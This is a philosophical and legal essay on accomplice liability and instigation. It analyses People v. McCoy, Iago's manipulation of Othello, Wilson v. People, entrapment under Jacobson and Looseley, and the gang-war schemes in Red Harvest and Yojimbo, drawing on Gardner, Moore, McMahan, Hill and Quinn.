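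The jury convicted both men of first-degree murder and two attempted murders. The state's Court of Appeal reversed McCoy's convictions because the trial judge had misdirected the jury about unreasonable self-defence. It also reversed Lakey's, partly because it held that an accomplice cannot be guilty of a greater offence than the actual killer when the two are tried together on the same evidence. One judge dissented from the reversal of Lakey's convictions, and the Supreme Court agreed to review only that reversal.

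The justices unanimously held that it had not. Their opinion treats a crime as an act together with a mental state. An accomplice answers for the principal's acts as well as her own, since by joining in she says in effect, "your acts are my acts", but her mental state is hers alone. The court quoted the criminal law scholar Joshua Dressler, who wrote that the participants' levels of guilt "float free" of one another. In one of his examples, a calm, sober person helps with a killing he has thought about in advance, while the killer is drunk or provoked. The helper may be guilty of first-degree murder and the killer only of manslaughter.

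The court also relied on *People v. Williams* (1977), in which a woman struggling with a man begged her sister to shoot him, and the sister did. The sister was acquitted, but the woman's murder conviction stood on the theory that she had used her sister as an innocent agent. Since an instigator can be guilty of murder even when the killer is innocent, the justices saw no reason to treat her more leniently when the killer is guilty of some crime.

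The court then imagined a man, "let us call him Iago", who falsely tells Othello that Desdemona is having an affair, hoping that Othello will kill her in a fit of jealousy. Othello does so without further help. Depending on the circumstances, he might be guilty only of manslaughter, because he killed in the heat of passion. Iago would still be guilty of murder if he acted with malice. Under the court's rule, the guilt of someone who helps or induces another to kill depends on the combined acts of all the participants and on that person's own mental state. Lakey's murder conviction could therefore stand even if a second jury convicted McCoy of a lesser crime or acquitted him.

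This rule is hard to reconcile with the court's remark that an accomplice to murder must know and share the killer's murderous intent. Othello has such an intent, so Iago can share it. But the court also quotes with approval Dressler's example of a person who encourages someone else's carelessness in the hope that it will kill, and a careless killer has no murderous intent to share.

Iago's motive is irrelevant under the rule. He is a murderer because he intended the death and had no partial defence of his own. He would be just as guilty if he had told the same lie because he sincerely believed Desdemona was a Turkish spy. Othello's jealousy counts only because it may have overwhelmed his self-control, not because the law treats it as a good reason for killing.

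If guilt depends on each person's own mind, an accomplice should also sometimes be guilty of a lesser crime than the killer. California long made an exception for crimes that were a "natural and probable consequence" of the crime the accomplice meant to assist, and the *McCoy* court left that doctrine aside. Kadish describes a man who told his followers to get information from someone "at any cost". One of them shot the person dead, and the man who gave the order was guilty of first-degree murder although he had not intended any killing. Kadish objected that such rules allow people to be convicted of crimes for which they lack the required culpability. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar English rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and California's legislature restricted its own in 2018.

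Yeager accepts the court's treatment of Iago, but he thinks Lakey should not have been convicted as an accomplice to murder. Lakey tried to kill people himself and missed, which is attempted murder; he did not help McCoy. Yeager counts an act as help only if it falls outside the elements of the crime, such as luring the victim into a trap. Shooting at the victim is an attempt to commit the crime oneself. Yeager finds no evidence in the record that the two men had an agreement, or that either encouraged the other or gave him a weapon.

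The difference mattered to Lakey because attempted murder carried a base term of seven years, while first-degree murder carried 25 years to life. Prosecutors chose not to retry McCoy, and his murder conviction was replaced with manslaughter, which left him with a sentence of 32 years and four months. Lakey, who had hit nobody, had received 46 years and four months.

The criticism is persuasive, and it means Iago is a better example of the court's rule than the case the court was deciding. Othello would not have killed his wife without Iago's lie, but nothing in the court's account suggests that McCoy would have held his fire if Lakey's gun had jammed.

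### Gardner and Moore on causing someone to kill

Desdemona would have lived but for Iago's lie, so lawyers could hold that he caused her death. Moore (2007), in *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability*, thinks that to kill is to cause a death, and he rejects the view that another person's free act breaks the causal chain. He thinks this view makes the direct agent an "uncaused cause", as if human choices had no causes themselves. Where an instigator does cause a killing, he could be guilty as a principal, so accomplice liability is superfluous. Moore recognises that other accomplices do not cause the harm, such as those who only raise its chances, and Christopher Kutz denies that complicity requires causation at all.

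The legal philosopher John Gardner defended the distinction between principals and accomplices. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008) he set out the argument for doing away with it. With Iago and Othello in place of his symbols, it runs as follows:

1. Othello commits a wrong, as a principal, by causing Desdemona's death.
2. Iago commits a wrong, as an accomplice, by causing Othello to cause her death.
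3. If Iago causes Othello to cause her death, then Iago also causes her death.
4. So Iago commits, as a principal, the same wrong as Othello.
5. So there are no accomplices to wrongs of this kind, only principals.

Gardner finds several gaps in the argument. Two people who cause the same death may have different mental states and so commit different wrongs, which means step 4 does not follow. Even if step 4 were true, Iago might be in "double trouble", guilty both of killing and of getting someone else to kill, so there would still be accomplices.

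His main objection is to step 3. He accepts that if Iago contributes causally to Othello's act, and the act contributes causally to the death, then Iago contributes to the death. But causing is only one way of contributing. Others include procuring, inducing and failing to prevent, and people who contribute in different ways may commit different wrongs.

None of this depends on free will. In an earlier article, *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) imagines paying a hitman to kill an enemy. Gardner would cause the death through the hitman, whose power to change his mind would matter no more, causally, than a change in the wind after someone has thrown a ball. Yet the hitman, not Gardner, would be the killer, and "there can be only one". On this account, killing is causing a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. Gardner thinks the distinction has a moral basis,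 since people answer directly for their own actions and for other people's only so far as they contribute to them.

This removes the puzzle about derived guilt. Iago's wrong includes Othello's killing as its result, but it is his own wrong, committed with his own intention, and it may well be the worse of the two. Gardner is less convincing on whether Iago is also a killer. He may be right that step 3 fails as a general rule. If a falling rock makes a walker duck, and ducking saves her life, few people would say the rock saved her life. But Iago's lie had exactly the result he intended, and Gardner himself grants that an accomplice sometimes causes the result through the principal. Gardner's case therefore depends on his definition of killing.

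Innocent agents are a problem for that definition. Gardner allows that a person can kill by accident and without fault. A courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb would then seem to have killed the recipient, and the sender, who contributed to a killing by someone else, would not be a killer. Almost everyone would say the opposite. Gardner could answer that the courier does not kill because the sender does, but that assumes what the definition was supposed to settle. *Williams* is a harder case, because the sister who fired certainly killed the man. Gardner could call the other woman an accomplice and add that this may be just as bad, but then knowing who the killer was would not tell us who deserves a murderer's punishment.

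Duff gives another reason for keeping complicity separate. In *Is Accomplice Liability Superfluous?*, he argues that even if Moore is right about the accomplice's act, the accomplice's intention and foresight leave room for a distinct kind of liability. Iago, for example, could have poisoned Desdemona himself, but that would have defeated his purpose, because he wanted Othello to kill her. Calling Iago a cause of her death is accurate but leaves out what he did to Othello.

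### How far the lie excuses Othello

We can judge how far Iago's deception excuses Othello by supposing that the lie had been true. If the gun in the *Howe* example had really held blanks, the person who fired it would have killed nobody. If the beer can had been a gun and its owner had been about to shoot, McCoy would have been defending himself. But if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello would still have had no right to kill her. Since her infidelity could not have justified the killing, his false belief in it cannot excuse him as the belief about blanks excuses the gunman.

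Lanham describes a man who forces a witness to give false evidence, on which a court convicts and executes an innocent person. If the witness was guilty of no crime, the man could be guilty of murder through a series of innocent agents: the witness, the judge, the jury and the executioner. Othello thinks of himself as something like that judge and executioner. Just before he kills Desdemona, he says she must die, "else she'll betray more men", as though he were protecting the public. But the judge and the executioner would have acted lawfully if the evidence had been true, whereas Othello would have acted unlawfully even if Desdemona had been unfaithful. Unlike Abelard's hangmen, he has no court's sentence to carry out and has not been appointed as an executioner.

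The same speech makes a manslaughter verdict less likely. A killer in the heat of passion has lost control, whereas Othello stands over the bed reflecting that he can relight a candle but not a life. The 2009 Act in England excludes anyone who acts in "a considered desire for revenge", and it does not let sexual infidelity alone count as grounds for losing control. An English jury today might well convict Othello of murder, which would make him and Iago guilty of the same crime.

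If a court reduced Othello's crime, it would do so because of his passion, and a husband whose wife really had been unfaithful could make the same plea. California courts treat a reasonable but false belief in the provocation much like a true one, so Othello is no better off in law than he would be if Desdemona had been unfaithful.

Iago's lie may count for more morally. If blame depends on the reasons people act on, as Scanlon holds, Othello deserves blame for killing out of jealousy and a false idea of justice, but not for wanting an innocent woman dead. Psychologists have also measured how much people excuse someone manipulated by another person.

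Othello's blame need not reduce Iago's. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person can be fully, though not solely, to blame for another's free act by intentionally creating the conditions that cause it, even without threatening or deceiving anyone. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, from whom Kadish took the Othello example, seems to have had in mind an informant who tells the truth. If Desdemona had been having an affair, and Iago had reported it accurately in the hope that Othello would kill her, then by Blomberg's standard he could be just as blameworthy for her death.

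How much the deception excuses Othello also depends on how easily he could have seen through it. Abelard excused the men who crucified Christ only if their ignorance was not negligent. In the first act, Desdemona's father accuses Othello of winning her by witchcraft, and the Venetian senate hears her testimony before clearing him. McAdams points out that Othello denies her the same procedure in the last act. She begs him to send for Cassio and question him, but Othello has already arranged for Iago to have Cassio killed.

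## Wilson v. People: helping a burglar in order to have him caught

Iago wanted the crime he encouraged to succeed, but some people encourage or help with a crime because they want it to end in an arrest. In 1938 a man named Wilson lifted a burglar through a window of a Colorado drugstore and then ran to telephone the police. He did it because of a grudge over a wristwatch. A jury convicted him as the burglar's accomplice, but the Colorado Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Wilson v. People* (1939).

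### The burglary

On the night of 19 February 1938, Wilson was in Johnson's Cafe in Sterling, Colorado. His father was the deputy district attorney, and Wilson worked for him. Dwight Pierce, a hotel janitor who had been drinking, came in and persuaded Wilson to help him find more liquor. Wilson got him a bottle of sloe gin, and while they were drinking it Wilson's watch disappeared. He accused Pierce of taking it. They argued so loudly that they had to leave, and they kept arguing in a second cafe and then in the furnace room of Pierce's hotel.

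In between, Pierce talked about burglaries he had done, including one at the Wheat Growers Cafe several days before. He listed tools for future jobs, and Wilson said he could get them. Burglary was Pierce's idea, though the evidence conflicted on who first suggested Hecker Brothers' Drugstore. At the drugstore, Wilson lifted Pierce to break the glass in the transom, the small window above the door, then lifted him again so he could crawl through. While Pierce went to the cash register, Wilson ran to his father's office and called the police. When he came back, Pierce handed him two or three bottles of liquor through the transom, and Wilson set them on the cement.

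Wilson told the police who was inside. When an officer asked how he knew, he answered, "I boosted him in." Pierce escaped through the back door, but Wilson tracked him to his hotel room and identified him. He told the police that he had joined in to get even with Pierce for taking the watch, and that he saw no other way to get it back. Later that evening he added that he had wanted to catch Pierce in the act and turn him over to the authorities.

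Prosecutors charged Wilson with aiding a burglary and a larceny (theft). The trial judge told the jury that anyone who tries to detect a crime "must himself stop short of lending assistance". Wilson had never denied helping, so this instruction left the jury little to decide. The Supreme Court of Colorado held that the jury should have decided whether he helped with felonious intent. It ordered a new trial rather than declaring him innocent, since the justices thought there was enough evidence for a jury to consider, and a second jury might have disbelieved him.

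### Intending theft and wanting revenge

Larceny requires an intention to deprive the owner of the goods permanently. Pierce had that intention, but Wilson, by his own account, did not, because he expected the police to arrive within minutes and the drugstore to keep its money and liquor. The court quoted a rule that a person who assists at the scene must share the principal's criminal intent. It also quoted *Wharton's Criminal Law*, a standard treatise, on detectives who pretend to join a theft. According to the treatise, they cause the goods to be carried off "but not the ultimate loss by the owner", and may have "the most unworthy of motives" without intending to steal.

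Wilson wanted revenge on Pierce and could get it without Hecker Brothers losing anything, so proof of his spite did not prove that he meant to rob them. The justices suspected that the jury had paid more attention to his motives than to his intent. The prosecution did not have to prove a motive in the Field case, while in Wilson's case it could easily prove a bad motive and still fail to prove intent.

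The grudge helped Wilson as evidence, because a man who wants another man arrested has a good reason to call the police, which makes his story easier to believe. The court relied on *Price v. People*, an Illinois case in which a man went along on a robbery with an unloaded gun. He had told a constable the day before who would commit it, when and where. The Illinois judges thought that no sane person who was guilty would have done that. Wilson had warned nobody in advance, so his defence depended more on the telephone call and his reason for making it.

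The court's reasoning fits larceny better than burglary. Burglary is complete, roughly, once someone breaks into a building intending to steal, and Wilson wanted Pierce to do that. If an accomplice need only intend that the principal commit the crime, Wilson could be guilty of aiding the burglary but not the larceny. If an accomplice must also share the intention to steal, Wilson is guilty of neither, and the rule the court quoted supports this second view.

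A drug sale is a harder case because an undercover officer who buys heroin wants the sale to go through, and the seller needs no further intention that the officer lacks. The Colorado justices allowed that for some offences any assistance might be enough for guilt. Police therefore often need official permission as well as an innocent state of mind. The FBI calls such conduct "otherwise illegal activity". *The Possible World Defense* (Blog of the APA, 2019) uses this phrase to explain a sting as an undercover operation in which officers or informants gather evidence by doing things that would normally be crimes.

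Yeager (1996), in *Helping, Doing, and the Grammar of Complicity*, offers a different reason for leniency toward Wilson. He argues that the law should punish helpers for the risk they create when, with an antisocial attitude, they associate themselves with someone else's criminal purpose. Wilson made the break-in more likely, but he made Pierce much less likely to get away with anything, and he never shared Pierce's purpose.

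None of this shows that Wilson was entitled to help with the burglary. The Heckers lost a pane of glass, and nothing suggests that anyone had asked them whether their shop could be used to catch Pierce. Pierce had also just admitted to burgling the Wheat Growers Cafe, and Wilson could have reported that to his father without helping with another burglary.

### Changing one fact at a time

If Wilson had held no grudge and had wanted only to protect Sterling's shopkeepers, he would still have had no intention to steal, so the legal result would be the same. Most people would think better of him, and on Scanlon's view only that judgment of him would change. The Heckers would still have a broken window they did not agree to, and Wilson could still have reported the earlier burglary.

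Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022) would probably disagree. In *Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing*, they hold that leading someone into wrongdoing is harder to justify if the instigator does not intend it to prevent a later wrong that is at least as bad. Only a public-spirited Wilson would have had that intention, not one who cared only about getting even. Scanlon could reply that if Pierce is in jail, the next shop is equally safe whatever Wilson wanted. This is a good reply unless the two Wilsons would act differently. The public-spirited one might well have warned the Heckers. But then the warning would make the difference to permissibility, and a spiteful man could have given it too.

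If Wilson had kept one of the bottles, he would have been a thief, however much he also wanted Pierce arrested. The Colorado court followed *State v. Bigley*, an Idaho burglary case, which held that a person's guilt depends on his intent at the time of the crime. Wilson would therefore have been an accomplice to the burglary if he had planned to keep a bottle before he lifted Pierce, but guilty only of stealing the bottle if he took it on impulse afterwards. Keeping it is impermissible in both cases, and it would still have been theft if he had acted out of public spirit and kept the bottle as a reward for his trouble.

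Suppose instead that one of the Heckers had been asleep in the back room and Pierce had struck him. The outcome would be much worse, but whether Wilson was permitted to help depends on the risk he could see at the time. If he knew that someone slept there and that Pierce was violent, he should not have lifted Pierce in, even if nobody got hurt. If he had no reason to expect anyone there, the injury does not make his help impermissible. At most it adds to his blame, and Abelard would deny even that because of his view of luck.

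Most American courts treat real accomplices severely in such cases. The entry *Accomplices* describes a getaway driver who is liable for murder because a store clerk dies of a heart attack when the robber confronts him. But that rule applies to a driver who intends to help with the robbery. If Wilson was not a party to the burglary, he would presumably be liable only for his own carelessness.

Finally, suppose Pierce had never stolen anything and Wilson had talked him into the burglary over the gin. Wilson would still not intend the Heckers to lose their stock, so under the Colorado court's rule he might be no more guilty of larceny than before. But it would be much harder to justify what he did, because he would have turned Pierce into a burglar in order to have him caught. Hill and colleagues count it as a separate aggravating feature if the instigator believes that the other person is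 not disposed to do anything as bad in the future. The public would gain little from the arrest, and Pierce would have become a criminal because of a watch that Wilson only suspected him of taking.

### *Jacobson* and *Looseley*

If Wilson had talked Pierce into stealing, Pierce would have had no defence of entrapment, because Wilson was acting for himself. If a police officer had done it, an American court might have acquitted Pierce. *The Serpent Beguiled Me And I Did Eat*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, traces the entrapment defence to a Supreme Court decision of 1932 and says that earlier courts generally rejected the argument. In 1864 a New York court called it a plea "as ancient as the world", because Eve had tried it in Paradise.

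In *Rethinking Entrapment*, Colquitt (2004) describes two American tests for entrapment. Most jurisdictions use a subjective test, based mainly on whether the defendant was predisposed to commit that type of crime. A minority use an objective test, based on what the police did.

The leading modern case on predisposition is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson had ordered two magazines containing photographs of naked boys from a bookstore when federal law still allowed it. A 1984 Act made it a crime to receive sexually explicit depictions of children through the mail. Two government agencies found his name on the bookstore's mailing list and wrote to him, posing as five organisations and a pen pal, to see whether he would break the new law. After 26 months of these letters, he placed an illegal order, and a jury convicted him.

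The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted Justice Byron White's rule that prosecutors must prove a disposition to commit the crime "prior to first being approached by government agents". The earlier order could not prove that disposition by itself, because it had been legal. The Court contrasted Jacobson with someone who is offered an opportunity and promptly takes it.

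Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?*, explain that entrapment is not a defence in England and Wales, but a judge may exclude the evidence or stop the prosecution by staying the proceedings. In *R v Looseley* (2001), which decided two drug cases together, the House of Lords asked chiefly whether the police had done more than give the defendant an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime. In one case, an undercover officer rang a man whose number he had got in a pub and asked for heroin. The man supplied it, and his conviction stood. In the other, officers offered a man cheap cigarettes and kept asking him for heroin until he found them some. The Lords held that the trial judge had been entitled to stop that case.

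A habitual dealer whom the police pester for months would probably lose under *Jacobson*, because he was ready to sell before they met him, but he might win under *Looseley*. A person with a clean record who accepts an ordinary offer at once gets no help from *Looseley*, and perhaps little from *Jacobson*, under which prompt acceptance is evidence of a disposition to commit the crime.

The *Jacobson* test concerns the target's state of mind, not the officers' motives. In *Looseley*, however, Lord Nicholls treated the reason for the operation as relevant and said that the police must act in good faith and not as part of a malicious vendetta. A policeman with Wilson's grudge might therefore have fared worse in an English court than Wilson did in Colorado. But Lord Nicholls added that reasonable suspicion is one way to establish good faith, and an officer who had heard Pierce talk about the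 Wheat Growers Cafe would have had reasonable suspicion.

Passing a legal test does not make a sting morally permissible. Volokh's *"Entrapment" Arguments, and False Alternatives* quotes a California court's version of the objective test, which lets police offer a suspect an opportunity but not badger or cajole the suspect in ways likely to make a normally law-abiding person commit the crime. Justice Mosk agreed that the result in that case was legally sound, but wrote separately to express his "reservations about the morality of the conduct by the police".

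### Whether the state may create the crimes it punishes

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin examined the use of deception to produce a crime where law enforcement officials can observe it in a 1985 essay, reprinted in 1988, titled after Eve's plea, *The serpent beguiled me and I did eat*. The law forbids certain acts, and an officer who invites citizens to commit one is in effect telling them to do it. Dworkin thought this unfair to the citizen and "conceptually incoherent". According to Hill and colleagues, he seems to have objected only when the police lack good reason to think the target is already engaged in that sort of crime. Without such reason, he thought, a sting creates crime instead of detecting it.

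Hill and colleagues doubt that creating a crime and detecting it can be separated in this way. An officer who persuades a man to sell heroin, and films him doing it, has done both. He has not contradicted the law in words either, since asking for heroin does not imply that selling it is legal. But he cannot both create a crime and prevent it. Because preventing crime is part of the job of the police, Hill and colleagues think the best version of the objection is that the officer is pursuing an end opposed to one he has as a police officer.

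The objection is still a weak argument for banning all entrapment. Police may sensibly let a gang's errand boy get away with something small to find out who the boss is. Similarly, creating a small crime to prevent a large one does not seem incoherent. Hill and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to rule out every case must hold that police have an absolute duty never to create crimes. The charge of incoherence does not prove this moral claim, which would also rule out much other undercover work.

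Hill and colleagues also discuss Jonathan Carlson, who considers whether it is absurd for a government to encourage the injuries its laws exist to prevent. He replies that most stings injure nobody because, for example, the hired assassin is a policeman or the drugs are destroyed. Hill and colleagues point to exceptions, such as a sting in which an agent encourages robbers to hold up a bank where police are waiting, knowing that the robbery will terrify bystanders before the arrests. Wilson's sting is also a mild exception, since it left the Heckers with broken glass.

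Motive matters again here because only an officer who is trying to prevent crime can use the reply about small and large crimes. An officer who entraps people to win promotion or meet an arrest quota cannot, and Hill and colleagues accept that the charge of incoherence might then hold even without an absolute duty. But this is mainly a criticism of how that officer reasons. A chief deciding whether to approve the operation should ask how strong the suspicion is, how much pressure the officer will apply and who might get hurt. The officer's wish for promotion matters to that decision mainly because it suggests he may push too hard or pick easy targets.

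In their other article, Hill and colleagues ask whether one may ever intend that someone else do wrong. They adapt a real event from 1842, when John Francis shot at Queen Victoria a day after a failed first attempt. Suppose Prince Albert sees Francis loading his pistol and keeps quiet until Francis points it, so that he will be caught in the act. They judge that Albert acts permissibly, although he intends Francis to do something impermissible. The example is convincing only if Albert can count on stopping the shot. If he can, then intending another's wrong is not always impermissible, and Wilson cannot be condemned merely for wanting Pierce to break in. Aquinas's ban on inducing sin would still permit Albert's silence but forbid many sting operations.

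They do object to *asking* for the crime. An officer who requests drugs allies himself morally with the sale, much as a liar vouches for a falsehood in a way that someone who only misleads does not. The target can fairly protest, "But you asked me to!", while a thief who takes a wallet that the police left in the street cannot. On this view entrapment is not always wrong, but it is always harder to justify than leaving a temptation in someone's way. Wilson's case suggests that actions can also form such an alliance, since lifting a man through a window seems to involve the helper in the burglary at least as closely as asking him to climb in.

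Defenders of stings answer Dworkin that the police only reveal a disposition the target already had. This is most plausible when the offer is ordinary and the suspect accepts it at once, as Looseley did. It is much less plausible when the offer is lavish or the police persist, because a large enough inducement would persuade almost anyone. After 26 months of letters, it was hard to tell whether Jacobson placed his order because of a disposition he already had or because of the letters.

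Even a real disposition to commit crimes does not show who created a particular one. Hill and colleagues point out that someone with a record of similar offences will not take every chance to commit another. Pierce would probably have committed another burglary. But he had been drinking and needed someone to lift him to the transom, so without Wilson he might have gone to bed that night.

### Why the person who was tempted is still guilty

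Wilson's motive, good or bad, could not excuse Pierce. Pierce was mistaken about why Wilson was helping him, but he knew that he was climbing into someone else's shop to steal from it, and Wilson's reason played no part in his own. If Wilson had convinced him that the Heckers wanted someone to fetch the liquor for them, Pierce would have been mistaken about the act itself and might have been an innocent agent.

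Larceny is taking property without the owner's consent. If the Heckers had set the trap themselves and arranged for someone to hand Pierce the bottles, their consent might have left him guilty only of an attempt, regardless of why they gave it.

The entrapment defence may not show that a tempter's conduct can clear the person tempted, because it applies only when the tempter is the government. *Entrapment Through the Lens of the Actio Libera in Causa* (2013) points out that this limit is hard to explain. The defendant seems just as blameworthy whoever tempted him. Gideon Yaffe discusses this as the problem of private entrapment in *The Government Beguiled Me* (2005). Some people justify the defence by saying that temptation reduces the defendant's culpability, and others by saying that the government behaved objectionably. The problem counts against the first justification, since temptation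 by a private person ought to reduce culpability just as much.

The philosopher Hughes defended a version of the first justification, arguing that temptation divides a person's will against itself and so compromises the autonomy that responsibility requires. Hill and colleagues reply that a temptation people can resist need not compromise their autonomy, and that any compromise is a matter of degree. At most this gives the target a partial excuse. Jacobson may deserve less blame than a man who went looking for illegal material, but he would deserve the same amount if a commercial pornographer had sent him the same letters for the same 26 months.

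The second justification explains the English practice better. A judge who stays a prosecution refuses to let the state punish a man for a crime that its own officers improperly led him to commit, but does not find him innocent. If Pierce had been honest and Wilson had talked him into the burglary, Wilson would have had little standing to reproach him, but the Heckers could still have done so, and the state could still have tried Pierce.

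## Red Harvest and Yojimbo: turning criminals on each other to applause

Wilson wanted Pierce arrested, but the heroes of *Red Harvest* and *Yojimbo* want their criminals dead, and they get other criminals to do much of the killing. Audiences have generally enjoyed this. Unlike Desdemona's death, these stories raise the question of whether an instigator does anything wrong when the people who die are themselves killers.

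### Personville

In *Red Harvest* (1929), Dashiell Hammett sends a nameless detective to Personville, a mining city that people call Poisonville. Elihu Willsson owns the mines, the bank and both newspapers. In 1921 he hired gunmen to break a strike, but they stayed and took the city from him. Now Pete the Finn runs the bootlegging, Lew Yard deals in stolen goods and Max Thaler controls the gambling. Noonan, the chief of police, works with them. Willsson pays the detective to clean up the city but then withdraws his support. The detective carries on anyway by setting the gangs against each other.

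His method is clearest at what he calls a peace conference. Noonan has been hunting Thaler, whom he blames for his brother's death, but after a week of killings he has lost his nerve and wants to stop. The detective suggests that the gang leaders meet at Willsson's house. There, he pretends to clear up their misunderstandings by telling them what each has done to the others. Noonan set up a bank robbery to frame Thaler. Reno Starkey, one of Yard's men, carried it out, left Thaler's right-hand man dead at the scene, and has since murdered Yard. The detective believes all this. His only lie is that Noonan knew all along that someone else had killed his brother. Thaler leaves first, and that night he shoots Noonan dead outside Noonan's house.

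Afterwards the detective goes to see Dinah Brand, who sells the gangsters' secrets. He counts sixteen killings in less than a week and tells her he is afraid of "going blood-simple like the natives". He has arranged killings before, when he thought them necessary, but he has never enjoyed it until now. At the table he looked at Noonan, knew the man would probably be dead within a day, and "felt warm and happy inside". At first he says that Willsson's desertion left him no other way to do the job, but a few minutes later he admits that he could have gone to Willsson that afternoon, shown him that the gang leaders were ruined, and finished the job legally with his backing. He had them killed because it was easier, surer and, in his present mood, more satisfying.

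The next morning he wakes up holding an ice pick that is stuck in Dinah's chest. He does not know whether he killed her until the dying Starkey confesses near the end of the book. One of the detective's colleagues suspects him, and he sends the man home. A reviewer for the book blog The Invisible Event (2021) is less inclined to blame the city for the change in him. The reviewer says he seems to enjoy the violence, and points out that he admits early on to a personal vendetta because he dislikes being shot at.

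### Yojimbo

Akira Kurosawa's film *Yojimbo* (1961) has a similar plot. Kurosawa named a film adaptation of another Hammett novel, *The Glass Key*, as a source, though many critics think *Yojimbo* is closer to *Red Harvest*. In 1860 a masterless samurai walks into a town where two gangs are fighting over gambling. He hires himself out to both sides. When they agree to a truce, he wrecks it by capturing two killers who work for one boss and selling them to the other. One gang eventually sets fire to the other's headquarters and cuts people down as they come out. The samurai then kills most of the winners himself.

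Kurosawa makes it easy to approve of the hero's turning the gangs on each other. Criterion's *Yojimbo* essay observes that neither gang is in the right, and that the gangsters are so grotesquely wicked that they become ludicrous and win no sympathy. An earlier version of the essay, *West Meets East*, quotes the critic Pauline Kael's description of the hero as "the bodyguard who kills the bodies he's hired to guard". He also rescues a woman held by one gang and gives her family his pay. Unlike Hammett's detective, he never worries about what the killing is doing to him. The ending leaves some room for doubt, because Deep Focus Review notes that only a few townspeople are left when he says his careless goodbye.

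### Liability, necessity and proportion

The argument for approving of both men goes roughly like this:

1. The gangsters are liable to be killed.
2. The people who kill them are guilty already, so no innocent person has to become a killer.
3. The deaths free the town.
4. So the man who sets the gangsters on each other does nothing wrong.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan gave the standard modern account of liability in *Killing in War* (2009). On this account, attacking people who are liable to attack does not wrong them, and they have no justified complaint. People typically become liable to defensive force by being morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to someone else.

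McMahan distinguishes liability from desert. If a murderer deserves to suffer, there is a reason to make him suffer even if it helps nobody. Harming someone who is merely liable has to achieve something, such as stopping the threat he poses. The harm therefore has to be necessary, so a man whom the police could safely arrest is not liable to be shot. It also has to be proportionate, so a bicycle thief is not liable to be shot even if nothing else will stop him. McMahan applies a separate test of proportion to harm that falls on people who are not liable. The criminal law theorist Kimberly Ferzan, in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* (2016), also treats necessity and proportion as part of what an aggressor forfeits, rather than as extra limits on the defender.

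Dinah may be right when she tells the detective that the gangsters "deserve all they get", but deserving it does not make them liable to be killed. Noonan's killing is the hardest for the detective to justify. Noonan had framed Thaler, and a raid he led had burned down one of Pete's warehouses and killed four of Pete's men. At some point, killing him may have been the only way to stop him. On the day of the conference, however, he was begging for peace, and the detective himself says there was a legal way to remove him. If so, killing him was unnecessary, and he was not liable to be killed.

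The detective may have been too hopeful about the legal way. When he asks after the conference whether he has Willsson's support, Willsson answers, "If you win." Willsson calls in troops only at the end, when most of the gang leaders are dead and the detective has threatened to publish Willsson's love letters. So the killings may have been necessary. But the detective did not think they were necessary when he arranged them, and he deserves blame for arranging them anyway, even if he was mistaken.

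The swordsman has a better claim to necessity, because the officials in his town take bribes and nobody else is coming to help. This may also explain the applause. In *Provocateurs*, Ferzan (2013) discusses a scene in *Gladiator* in which the hero kills an emperor who has taunted him about the murder of his wife and son, and the audience cheers. She argues that they cheer because the emperor's crimes deserve severe punishment and the legal order is too corrupt to punish him. Both conditions hold in Personville and in Kurosawa's town. But if she is right, audiences are applauding a punishment, and they would probably applaud as much even if the gangsters no longer threatened anyone.

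### Minor gang members and bystanders

Gang leaders are the easiest people to call liable. Late in the novel, the detective breaks into a warehouse and someone in the dark hits him with a table leg. The detective fires three shots and misses. His attacker is an old man whom the bootleggers hired as a night watchman two days earlier. Taking that job hardly made him liable to be killed in a gang war.

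At the start of Kurosawa's film, the hero meets a farming couple whose son has run off to join the gamblers. At the end he finds the boy, terrified, among the last of the gang, and sends him home. He can spare the boy because he is doing the fighting himself. A rival gang would probably have killed the boy with the rest. An instigator who works only through other people gives up most of his control over whom they kill, so he needs more confidence than a direct agent that everyone they might kill is liable.

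Some of the dead in Personville belong to no gang. Starkey kills Dinah because he thinks she has led him into a trap, and the detective has spent days encouraging this sort of suspicion. Dan Rolff, a sick man who is close to her, then stabs Thaler, mistakenly believing that Thaler killed her, and Thaler shoots him dead. The detective intends neither death, but he could expect a war between armed gangs to kill some people who had no part in it. On McMahan's account, their deaths count heavily against starting one.

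### Guilty killers and a free town

The detective did not corrupt anyone honest, which counts in his favour. Wilson would have corrupted an honest man if Pierce had never stolen before. But the killers' guilt does not make the killings permissible. If Noonan was liable to be killed, it would have been permissible for an honest man to kill him too. If he was not, Thaler murdered him and the detective deliberately brought the murder about, as Iago brought about Desdemona's.

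The killers' guilt may even weaken the argument. Ferzan holds that an aggressor forfeits his right only against people who know they must use defensive force. Thaler was taking revenge, so on her view he may have wronged Noonan, even if a citizen defending himself could have shot Noonan without wronging him. McMahan's definition does not obviously require this, since a shot fired in revenge can stop a threat just as well.

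These killers might not have killed each other without the detective, who revived a war that two of the main participants wanted to end. Noonan wanted peace, and Pete told the meeting that gunfights were bad for business and that he would use his own men to stop them. Calvin's robber, by contrast, would have robbed a house that night even if no one had redirected him to a different one.

As for freeing the town, the detective tells Willsson, who brought in the gunmen, that he will get his city back "all nice and clean and ready to go to the dogs again". In Kurosawa's town, the gangs have gone, but so have most of the people. A defender could fairly reply that a truce would have left the gangs in charge. That is a good defence of the swordsman but a weaker one of the detective, who thought he could get rid of the gangs through the law.

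### Quinn on removing people and using them

Both heroes intend deaths as a means, which the traditional doctrine of double effect forbids private persons to do. Quinn's revision of the doctrine also distinguishes two reasons for deliberately involving the victims. In what he called *eliminative* agency, the agent harms someone to remove an obstacle or threat that the person presents. In *opportunistic* agency, the agent benefits from the victim's presence.

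A useful test is whether the agent would have been just as well off if the victim had never been there. That is true of someone who shoots a sniper, but not of a terror bomber, who needs civilians to kill. Quinn thought opportunistic harm like the bomber's was harder to justify, because the agent treats the victim as material for his own purposes.

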